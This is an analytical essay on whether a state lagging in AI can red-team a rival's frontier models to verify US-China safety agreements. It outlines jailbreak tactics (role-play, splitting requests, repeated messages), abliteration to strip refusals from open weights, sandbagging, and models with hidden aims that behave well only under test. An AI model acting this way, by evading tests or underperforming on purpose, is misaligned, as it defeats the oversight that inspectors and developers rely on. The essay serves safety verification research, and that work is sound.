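# Whether a state that lags in AI can meaningfully red-team a leading state's models

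## Testing a rival's AI models, and the argument that a weaker state cannot do it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking or probing an AI model to find ways it fails or does harm. The name comes from military exercises where a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and some governments employ people to do this too. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2026) counts red-teaming among the most important ways companies find and fix problems before releasing a model to the public.

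In principle, a state could also red-team a foreign rival's models. Two governments might agree that neither country will release a model that can walk a novice through making a pathogen, and each might let the other's experts attack its models to check. But the states with the most reason to want such a check are rarely equally capable in AI. The leading state is the one whose best models are more capable, and the other is the lagging state. The lagging state's experts would have to find flaws in a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that is better than anything their own country has built, and they may not be able to.

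### What a red team does

A testing session starts with a list of things the model should not do, such as helping someone break into a hospital's computer network. The tester first asks for this help directly. If the model refuses, the tester might pose as a novelist or as the security engineer who runs the network, split the task into ten small questions that each look innocent, or send forty harmless messages before asking again. An input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is called a jailbreak. When testers find one, they record it, check that the answer would help an intruder (a model can comply but give a confident answer that is wrong or useless), and try the same method on the rest of the list. The team can then report an attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests for which it got the model to comply (for example, 12 in 100).

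Software can do much of this work. A team can have one model write thousands of attempts, read the target's replies and revise the attempts that came close, while another model grades the results. Much of the dispute about lagging states is over how good the attacking model has to be compared with its target. Researchers usually call the difference in general ability between the attacker and the target the capability gap, and they mostly measure it by benchmark scores.

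Besides checking what a model refuses to do, testers want to know what it could do at its best, such as whether it can find unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. It takes good instructions, suitable tools, many tries and sometimes extra training, and a team that does it badly will underestimate the model.

How much testers can learn depends largely on their access to the model. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer does. With white-box access they can also inspect the model's internal workings and its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Testers who have the weights can calculate which changes to an input make the model more likely to comply, while black-box testers have to guess. Having the weights also lets testers retrain the model to stop refusing and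 see what it can do. A developer might instead offer intermediate access, keeping the weights but lending the testers a version without its safeguards.

American experts already have more access to Chinese AI models than Chinese experts have to American ones. Most American frontier models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of open models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so American experts can examine many Chinese models in detail without asking permission. Chinese experts would need the weights to do the same with Claude or GPT, and they currently have to get around the companies' restrictions even to send a prompt.

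### What verification means

Verifying an agreement between states means checking that the other side is keeping it. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if Chinese officials say they take some risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, their American counterparts can't just take their word. Methods of verification already exist from the Cold War. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data.

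A missile silo is there to be photographed. A model's readiness to help with a weapon is a disposition, and it shows only when someone sends an input that brings it out. That is the case for red-teaming as a form of inspection. (Other proposals would check the chips and data centres behind a model and leave its behaviour alone.)

A company that red-teams its own model wants to find the flaws so it can fix them, but a state under inspection may prefer to leave some in place. The state also has a say in which version of the model the inspectors see, for how long, and with what access.

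### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and little came of them. Explanations differ somewhat. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy people who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies involved, attributes this to a reliance on generalists and a shortage of technical expertise at the talks.

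The subject came up again when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Sheehan writes that the two countries agreed after the summit to establish a government dialogue on AI. The agreement was loose. According to the Asia Society analysis, only Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, and Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe an idea that the leaders discussed but did not formalise.

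Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York in September. Lim and Kok report that Bessent told reporters on September 20 the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

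Trump and Xi met in Washington days later, and their governments published matching texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both texts announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel.

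In November the talks came closer to testing. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which puts the leaders' next meeting in Miami in mid-December.

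Neither government has publicly offered to let the other test its models. In an exchange of best practices, each side would use the shared methods on its own systems. Most outside proposals go no further. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two sides share testing protocols and red-teaming techniques. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and wants each country to make its own models safer in parallel. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further before the UN Security Council in September, calling for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments.

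Both the visiting red team and its host have reasons for caution. Singer wants the two sides to discuss how to structure red teams, but would forbid them to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or to share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. A visiting team would reveal much of this whenever it worked on the host's machines. The host's concern is distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities by collecting its outputs. On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, a charge China called groundless. If a Chinese red team sent an American model thousands of probing queries and recorded every answer, it might look much the same to the Americans.

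It is also unclear who would do the testing or who could promise access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most model-testing expertise in the US government, according to the Asia Society analysis, but it works under voluntary arrangements with the companies and has no control over releases. China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to the same analysis.

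The United States and China each examine the other's models without being invited to. CAISI, a US government body, has assessed Chinese models. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

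### The argument in five premises

The argument is that testing would achieve little for the lagging side even if Chinese testers were offered access to the best American models, or a third country's experts were offered access to the best Chinese ones.

1. Effective probing of a model needs attacking models close to the target's level, along with experts in the relevant fields and the tooling to run the attacks.
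2. A lagging state lacks these.
3. So when its testers look for a flaw and find none, that is little evidence that the flaw is absent.
4. The pairs of states for which verification matters most are unequal rivals.
5. No shared tool or pooled team that both rivals would accept makes up the difference.

If all five premises hold, mutual red-teaming cannot verify an agreement in the cases where verification matters most. The lagging state's experts could spend months testing the leading state's model, find no problems, and leave their government about as uncertain as before. The leading state could still test the lagging state's models, so the arrangement would verify only the lagging state's promises. It could even do harm if the lagging government took its experts' clean report at face value, or if the leading government presented that report as proof of compliance.

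This conclusion casts doubt only on null results, where the lagging state looks for a flaw and finds none. Unfortunately, an agreement would have to rest mostly on these results. The flaws the lagging state does find are still useful evidence, since a jailbreak works regardless of who wrote it. The conclusion also does not imply that the leading state's models are unsafe.

A null result from a weak tester is little evidence that a model has no flaws. A night watchman without a torch who reports that a warehouse is empty tells the owner almost nothing, because he would have reported the same with a burglar inside. He lacks detection power, the probability that a test finds a flaw of a given kind if the flaw is there. No experiment is needed to show that poor means make null results uninformative, since this follows from how evidence works. But how uninformative they are depends on the tester's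 detection power, which has to be estimated.

The claim that effective probing needs experts, tooling and attacking models "close to the target's level" can be tested empirically. Researchers can set weaker models on stronger ones and count the successes, and they can look at what human experts find without a strong model to help them. But the claim is unclear on two points. The first is how close the attacking models must be, since a state might trail by a few months or by several years. The second is whether models, experts and tooling are each indispensable or can substitute for one another. If each is indispensable, a state that lacks only the attacking models cannot probe effectively. If a good biologist can make up for a mediocre attacking model, a lag in models is much weaker evidence that the state will fail. The answer may well vary with the flaw, because getting a model to produce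 forbidden instructions is a different task from discovering a hidden aim.

Records show what a lagging state has and lacks, but they go out of date quickly. Lim and Kok report that observers see China as only slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge. Other states are much further behind, so a premise about what a lagging state has or lacks could be true of one country and false of another at the same time.

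The claim that verification matters most between unequal rivals is partly a judgment. It puts rivals first because, unlike allies, they have no other grounds for trusting each other. Whether particular rivals are unequal, and by how much, is a fact one can look up.

The claim that no shared tool or pooled team would close the gap combines a technical question with a political one. Engineers can test whether a common set of attacks, or a borrowed model, lets a weaker team find what a stronger one finds. Predicting whether both governments would accept such an arrangement requires a political judgment, because their officials accuse each other of theft and sabotage. A tool that worked perfectly might still be no use to Beijing if officials there suspected that Washington had built a blind spot into it.

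## How far behind rival states are, and in what

The argument's second premise is that a lagging state lacks what it needs to probe a leading state's models. Press reports about who is ahead in AI usually compare the quality of each country's best model. But a testing team also needs computing power to run its attacks, testing tools and staff who can use them, and people who know enough about nuclear weapons, pathogens, chemistry or hacking to judge a model's answers. It also helps to know how the rival built the model. A country can be months behind in one of these and years behind in another, and one with poor models may still have some of the world's best weapons physicists.

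### How analysts measure the lag in models

The best American models are closed and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so analysts often use the gap between closed and open-weight models as a stand-in for the gap between the United States and China.

The simplest way to measure the lag, used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is to take an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and find the first day a public closed model scored as high. On November 4, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had done better by December 3, so the lag had grown from 64 to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so two estimates made a month apart can differ even if neither country has released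 anything in between.

*How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) repeats this kind of lookup across 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Counting only Chinese open models barely changes the recent results.

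CAISI, the US government's testing body, uses a method from educational testing to estimate how far a model lags. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) assumes that each model i has ability θᵢ, each task j has difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looks for the date when the best American models had the Chinese model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group, does something similar with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

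Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, measured the gap by the length of tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla fitted a trend to these estimates, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

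| Source | What it compares with the American frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open models, length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
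| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| Ihle and colleagues | Open models, 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Some estimates fall outside this range. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute puts the gap at only a couple of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) includes a warning that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models "up to nine months" behind.

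Extrapolating these trends is risky. In mid-2026 the software vendor Doubleword, in *Prediction* (2026), extrapolated from past gaps that open models would fully catch up around December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), think the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work out what it did. By the paper's measurements, each catch-up has taken half as long as the last.

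### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI put the gap at eight. The model fell well behind on three of CAISI's tests that DeepSeek's report had left out, two of which were not public. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick unflattering ones. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its setup. Ihle and colleagues also found that the gap nearly doubles on private tests. They warn that some of this increase could be an artefact, because private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run the models badly.

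A gap in scores can also look small because the tests are too easy. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that on one set of competition mathematics problems, that Chinese model scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so neither could score much higher. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

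Long tasks tend to widen the gap because errors accumulate. Suppose a single mistake ends a 32-step attack, and one model gets each step right 98% of the time and another 95%. The first model finishes about half its attempts and the second about one in five. Two models that score only three points apart on a benchmark of short questions could therefore differ this much on long tasks.

Kimi K3, released in July, illustrates this. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put it about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards short coding and agent tasks, and four to five months behind on the ECI. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It reached step 17 of 32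 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

A model's lag in months and its gap in points can suggest different distances, even within a single index. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by four months and by 8 points on average this year. It also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right, because the gap in points compares the open model with the current leader, while the lag in months is counted from the day a closed model first reached the open model's level. If an American lab releases a much better model, the gap in points jumps at once, but the lag in months only starts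 to grow.

The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress is fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks less than a third as long. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since far exceeded that trend. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than its predecessors had, "but the months are denser now".

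A single index score is a poor guide to how good a state's attacking model is. Automated red-teaming involves planning, many attempts and learning from failures, so it resembles the long tasks more than the short ones. Chinese testers should therefore probably assume a lag closer to six months than three.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these measurements count from a model's release, which may come long after the company finished training it. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but gave access only to selected partners. The public first got a model of similar ability in June, when Claude Fable 5 came out. Counting from that release means starting about three and a half months late.

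Chinese companies hold models back too, so the true gap is larger than it appears only to the extent that American companies hold theirs back for longer, as they seem to at present. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

This matters for inspections because the most useful time to test a dangerous model is before its release. A Chinese team given an American model at that stage would be testing one several months ahead of any in the published comparisons.

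### Open weights as a floor

A state doesn't have to attack with a model it built itself. It can download the best open-weight model, run it on its own machines and remove its refusals so that it will write attacks when asked. AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often easily reverse the developer's refusal training. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and deletes it. Removing refusals may be unnecessary for hacking. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's testers, they simply asked again.

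The models available this way are good at hacking. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's red team, which Willison quotes, gave GLM-5.3 100 harder tasks that involve taking control of a running program. GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, only a few months older, had never succeeded.

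Any state with suitable chips can run an attacker model that is three to eight months behind the public frontier, whatever its own companies have built. The premise is therefore false if it means that a lagging state must use attackers that are years out of date.

The floor depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, nobody could recall the copies already in circulation, but every state that relied on them would fall another day behind with each day that passed.

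A team would need about twenty Nvidia H200s, a data-centre chip that CAISI uses for its tests, to hold Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in memory at one byte each. It would need three for GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion. A team that can't afford these chips could run models small enough for consumer graphics cards, which match the frontier within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

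Testing is also much cheaper than training. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A serious campaign might need thousands of runs, which most governments could still afford. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) cites several people who said that US chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing. Such a shortage is plausible for a company that has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one, but less plausible for a government that sets chips aside for inspections.

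### What a state cannot download

A downloaded model provides some subject expertise. AISI finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. A team without a virologist could ask the model whether an answer about a virus makes sense, but could not tell when the model was wrong. Checking answers about nuclear weapons is harder still, because the details that separate a working design from a useless one are mostly secret and may be missing from a model trained on public text. The people who know those details work for the few governments that have built such weapons.

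Some testing tools are public. CAISI runs some of its tests on Inspect, a free framework from AISI, and uses attacks it found online. But it also wrote private benchmarks and built a system that searches for attacks suited to each model. A new testing body would need engineers to build its own versions of these, and the engineers would need practice.

The United States has a large advantage over China in the fifth component, knowledge of how the rival built its model. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes how Moonshot's disclosures let outsiders study a giant model's design in some detail. Epoch AI lists training compute estimates for several Chinese open models, but none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The size of the American models is also largely guesswork, and scaling01 can offer only a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. Open weights don't reveal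 everything, since none of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's report came with a full account of its training data. Still, a tester who knows a model's design and safeguards can choose attacks to suit them, and Chinese testers would have to infer much of that information from the American model's replies.

### China, Russia and a small state

China's models are close behind the leading state's, and it has its own nuclear weapons, biologists and state hackers. It is weaker in organised testing. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is its official counterpart to the American and British institutes, but the Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that it had no dedicated staff or budget. These findings may understate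 its capacity, since CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Most of them appear in IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of government-linked bodies that do similar work to the foreign institutes.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is probably the agency with the most authority over testing. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, recommends it and its subordinate bodies as the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing. However, Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference describes Chinese regulators as still focused mainly on information security and content control. Experience checking whether a chatbot gives politically acceptable answers would be of limited use in checking whether it can help make a nerve agent.

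Chinese companies have also been uneven. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3 included none on hacking, biology or chemistry, according to scaling01. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 in June, but by August it was publishing them for GLM-5.3 and having outside partners test the model before it released the weights. China seems to have most of what a red team needs, but it is spread across companies, ministries and laboratories that don't yet work as a single team. A government that wanted to could probably fix this within a year or two.

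The measurements above compare American models with Chinese or open ones and do not cover Russia, whose developers are not competing at the frontier. Some already build on open models: T-Bank, a Russian bank, based the T-Pro model it released in 2024 on open weights from China's Alibaba. But Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, the laboratories that designed it, and capable hackers. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, the 2017 malware that spread from Ukraine and shut down companies around the world. A Russian team using a downloaded model to attack a leading state's model could judge the answers on warheads or network intrusion better than teams from most countries with stronger AI industries. It is less clear who would run the tests. The Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming has a research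 centre for trustworthy AI, but there is little public evidence that any Russian body tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

A country of five million people with no AI company, no weapons programme and no testing institute could rent a few chips, download GLM-5.3 and start sending attacks within weeks. Its attacking model would be as good as Russia's. It would recognise a successful jailbreak when the model stopped refusing and started giving instructions. But if the instructions were for enriching uranium, it would have nobody who could tell whether they would work. For this country, the second premise is true of experts and tooling, and it would need years to train or recruit the experts.

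## What a test must show to count as meaningful

If the small country's team got an American model to write working malware, others could check the result without trusting the team's skill or honesty. The team could share its exact prompts, and anyone with access to the same version of the model could send them again. Models answer with some randomness, so the checkers might send the prompts fifty times, count how often the malware came back, and run it on an isolated machine to see what it does. The team would still need a record of which version it tested, or the host could patch the flaw and deny that it had existed. If the answer was instead about enriching uranium, a specialist from another country could judge it.

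According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a confirmed flaw multiplies the odds that the model can produce the forbidden output by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would wrongly confirm a flaw. This factor does not depend on the finder's ability. If the procedure errs one time in fifty, even odds become fifty to one.

Nobody can replay a null result in this way, because repeating the failed attacks shows only that those attacks fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team that identifies no risks has not shown that the risks are low, and that teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. The result also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*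 (2026) says red-teaming is effective at identifying vulnerabilities, but adds that poor access and transparency often limit how much testing can show about safety.

### What a null result is worth

If 100 of 200 models have a serious flaw, a team with a detection power of 0.9 finds 90 of the flaws and misses ten. It also finds nothing in the 100 sound models, so it reports 110 null results, and ten of those models (9%) have the flaw. A team with a power of 0.3 misses 70 flaws and reports 170 null results, and 41% of those models have the flaw. A null result from the second team therefore lowers a government's estimate of the chance that a model is flawed only slightly, from 50% to 41%.

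This is Bayes' rule. If π is the probability of a flaw before the test and d is the detection power, the probability after a null result is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

If the team has probability d of finding a flaw that exists, a null result multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d. This assumes that the team never reports a flaw that isn't there, which is reasonable if others replay every finding.

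| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a null result, d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% | 8% |

How much a government learns from a test that finds nothing depends heavily on what it believed about its rival beforehand. A government that is already 90% sure of a flaw will still think it about as likely as not after a good team finds nothing. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models an inspecting state that does not know which of three types of state it faces: one that always violates the treaty, one that always complies, or one that would like to violate it but may hold back if the verification system is good enough.

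Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington always cheats, a 50% chance that it always complies, and a 30% chance that it cheats only if it can get away with it. If Chinese testers have a power of 0.9 and this is enough to deter opportunistic cheating, Washington will violate only if it is the type that always cheats. The probability of a violation is then 20% before the test and about 2% after a null result. If their power is 0.3 and this doesn't deter opportunistic cheating, the probability is 50% before the test and 41% after a null result. Weak testers therefore face more violations and also miss a larger share of them. Testing can deter only violations involving flaws the host knows about, because a developer can't choose to fix a flaw it hasn't noticed.

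Kaur calculates the detection power of the simplest kind of test, in which the tester sends a fixed list of n forbidden requests and counts the harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, independently, the test's power is the chance of seeing at least one, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used public list, has 520 prompts. It would catch a model that misbehaves once in 100 requests 99.5% of the time, but the figure falls to 41% for a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 requests and 5% for once in 10,000. Real lists do somewhat worse, because many of their prompts are variants of one another. By Kaur's formula, if the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the list is about as informative as a list of unrelated prompts half as long.

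None of this depends on the tester's skill. A lagging state can send 520 prompts as well as anyone, and can send 100,000 if the host allows it. Even 100,000 prompts can miss the rarest flaws. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 requests would show no failures in 37% of such tests.

When flaws are rare, a tester has to rely on skill rather than volume. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an expert campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If that campaign fails once, that one failure is as strong evidence of an acceptable model as about 4,400 clean answers from a passive list whose prompts draw out harm once in 1,000 tries. A state without experts or good attacking models would therefore be at a disadvantage. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run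 only one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start from the beginning.

A red team's success rate against acceptable models matters as much as its success rate against unsafe ones. Most models probably have some jailbreak, so the two governments would have to agree how easy a jailbreak must be before it counts as a flaw. Some teams will still break into models that meet that standard. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. If a team that breaks into 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones fails against it, that chance falls only to 40%. If a team that breaks into 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones fails, the chance falls to 10%. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models would be 90% for both teams. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses the wider question of when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

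### When testers do not know their own power

So far we have assumed that the testers know their power, but in practice they would have to guess. If a team thinks its power is either 0.9 or 0.3, with both equally likely, it can use the average of 0.6 for a single test. A null result then lowers a 50% prior to 29%.

Uncertainty about a test's power matters more when the team repeats the test. If the power were known to be 0.6, ten independent null results would leave about one chance in 10,000 of a flaw. If it is either 0.9 or 0.3, they leave more than one chance in 100, nearly all of it from the possibility that the power is 0.3. The problem is worse if the team's methods might never find this kind of flaw. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, no number of repetitions will bring the probability of a flaw below 17%. This is the more realistic worry for a lagging state, because its testers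 have never seen the flaws peculiar to more capable models. A second team helps only if its methods can find flaws that the first team's cannot.

A team can't estimate its power to detect flaws from its own record on foreign models. If it has tested ten and found nothing, the models may have been sound or the team may have missed their flaws, and the record would look the same either way. The team needs to be tested on models whose flaws somebody else already knows. Kaur calls such a model a positive control, and says laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often their testers find those flaws.

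A state could measure how well its testers find flaws at home, using open-weight models. One group would make, say, forty copies of a model and train a flaw into each of twenty. One copy might help with a cyberattack when the request is formatted as a school timetable, and another might insert a weakness into code for a certain kind of customer. The other twenty would get harmless extra training, so that the testers couldn't identify the flawed copies just by looking for signs of tampering. The testers would then examine all forty without knowing which were flawed. The share of planted flaws they found would estimate their chance of detecting such a flaw, and the number of flaws they reported in the clean copies would show how often they raise false alarms.

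Twenty flaws would give only a rough estimate of the testers' power. If they find 12, their power is probably between 0.36 and 0.81, so a later null result would lower the probability of a flaw from a prior of 50% to between 16% and 39%. Even if they find all 20, they can say with 95% confidence only that their power is at least 0.86, and a null result could still leave a 12% chance of a flaw.

The larger problem is that a lagging state can plant flaws only in models it has. Its testers would learn how well they do against a model at their own level, but they need to know how well they would do against a better one. Kaur notes that if a better model recognises that it is under test and behaves accordingly, the rate measured on the practice model will be too high. Planted flaws may also be unlike natural ones, since someone had to think of them first. The leading state could fix the mismatch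 in level by preparing practice copies of its own model, but it would then choose the flaws, and if it chose easy ones, the testers would overestimate their ability.

A measurement of a test's power to find flaws also goes out of date as models change. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter on arms control, says that "a technical problem once solved is never unsolved". For example, a camera that could count missile silos one year could count them the next. AI testers can't rely on this, because a method that finds nine in ten flaws in one model may find three in ten in its successor.

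### Four things a tester might want to know

Detection power depends on both the tester and the flaw, so a country has no single figure for it. Inspectors might ask whether someone can break a model's safeguards, what dangerous things the model can do, what it tends to do unprompted, and whether it has hidden aims. There is good reason to expect the tester's own level in AI to matter more for some of these questions than for others.

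A tester can break a model's safeguards without being as capable as the model. A strong attacking model should still help by producing many attempts and inventing new approaches, and it should help more as defences improve. If the testers fail to break the safeguards, the result is hard to interpret because the next attacker may think of a trick they didn't.

Dangerous abilities are often easier to recognise than to possess. A tester who cannot write an exploit can still see whether the model's exploit took over the server. When government testers gave Kimi K3 the 41 browser flaws, they did not need to be better hackers than the model to check whether its code had run on the target. Elicitation is the difficult part, and it depends more on engineers and (in biology or nuclear physics) subject experts than on having a strong model of one's own. A lagging state might have some trouble writing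 tasks for an ability that none of its own models has shown. It would have much more trouble with sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms and the tester has to outwit it.

Testers measure what a model does unprompted mostly by counting how often it does it. If an agent deletes files without permission once in every 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, by the same arithmetic as before. A lagging state can do this counting, but it may struggle to give the model realistic tasks, because the developer holds the records of how people really use it. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on one kind of input doesn't show how the model will behave on another,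 unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. The tester also has to understand what the model did, which is harder when the misbehaviour is one line in a large program.

A model with hidden aims may work against the tester. If it can tell a test from real use, it can behave well until the test ends. A thousand good answers may then all result from one decision, and by Kaur's argument they can't together provide more information than that decision does. The tester has to stage a situation that a more capable model mistakes for real use, or find the aim in the model's internal workings. A gap in ability should hinder the tester most in this search for hidden aims. Researchers can check this by training a secret objective into a model and having auditors look for it.

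The first premise, that effective probing needs attacker models close to the target in capability, is therefore most plausible when testers are looking for hidden aims and least plausible when they are measuring abilities that a computer can score.

### How good the verification has to be

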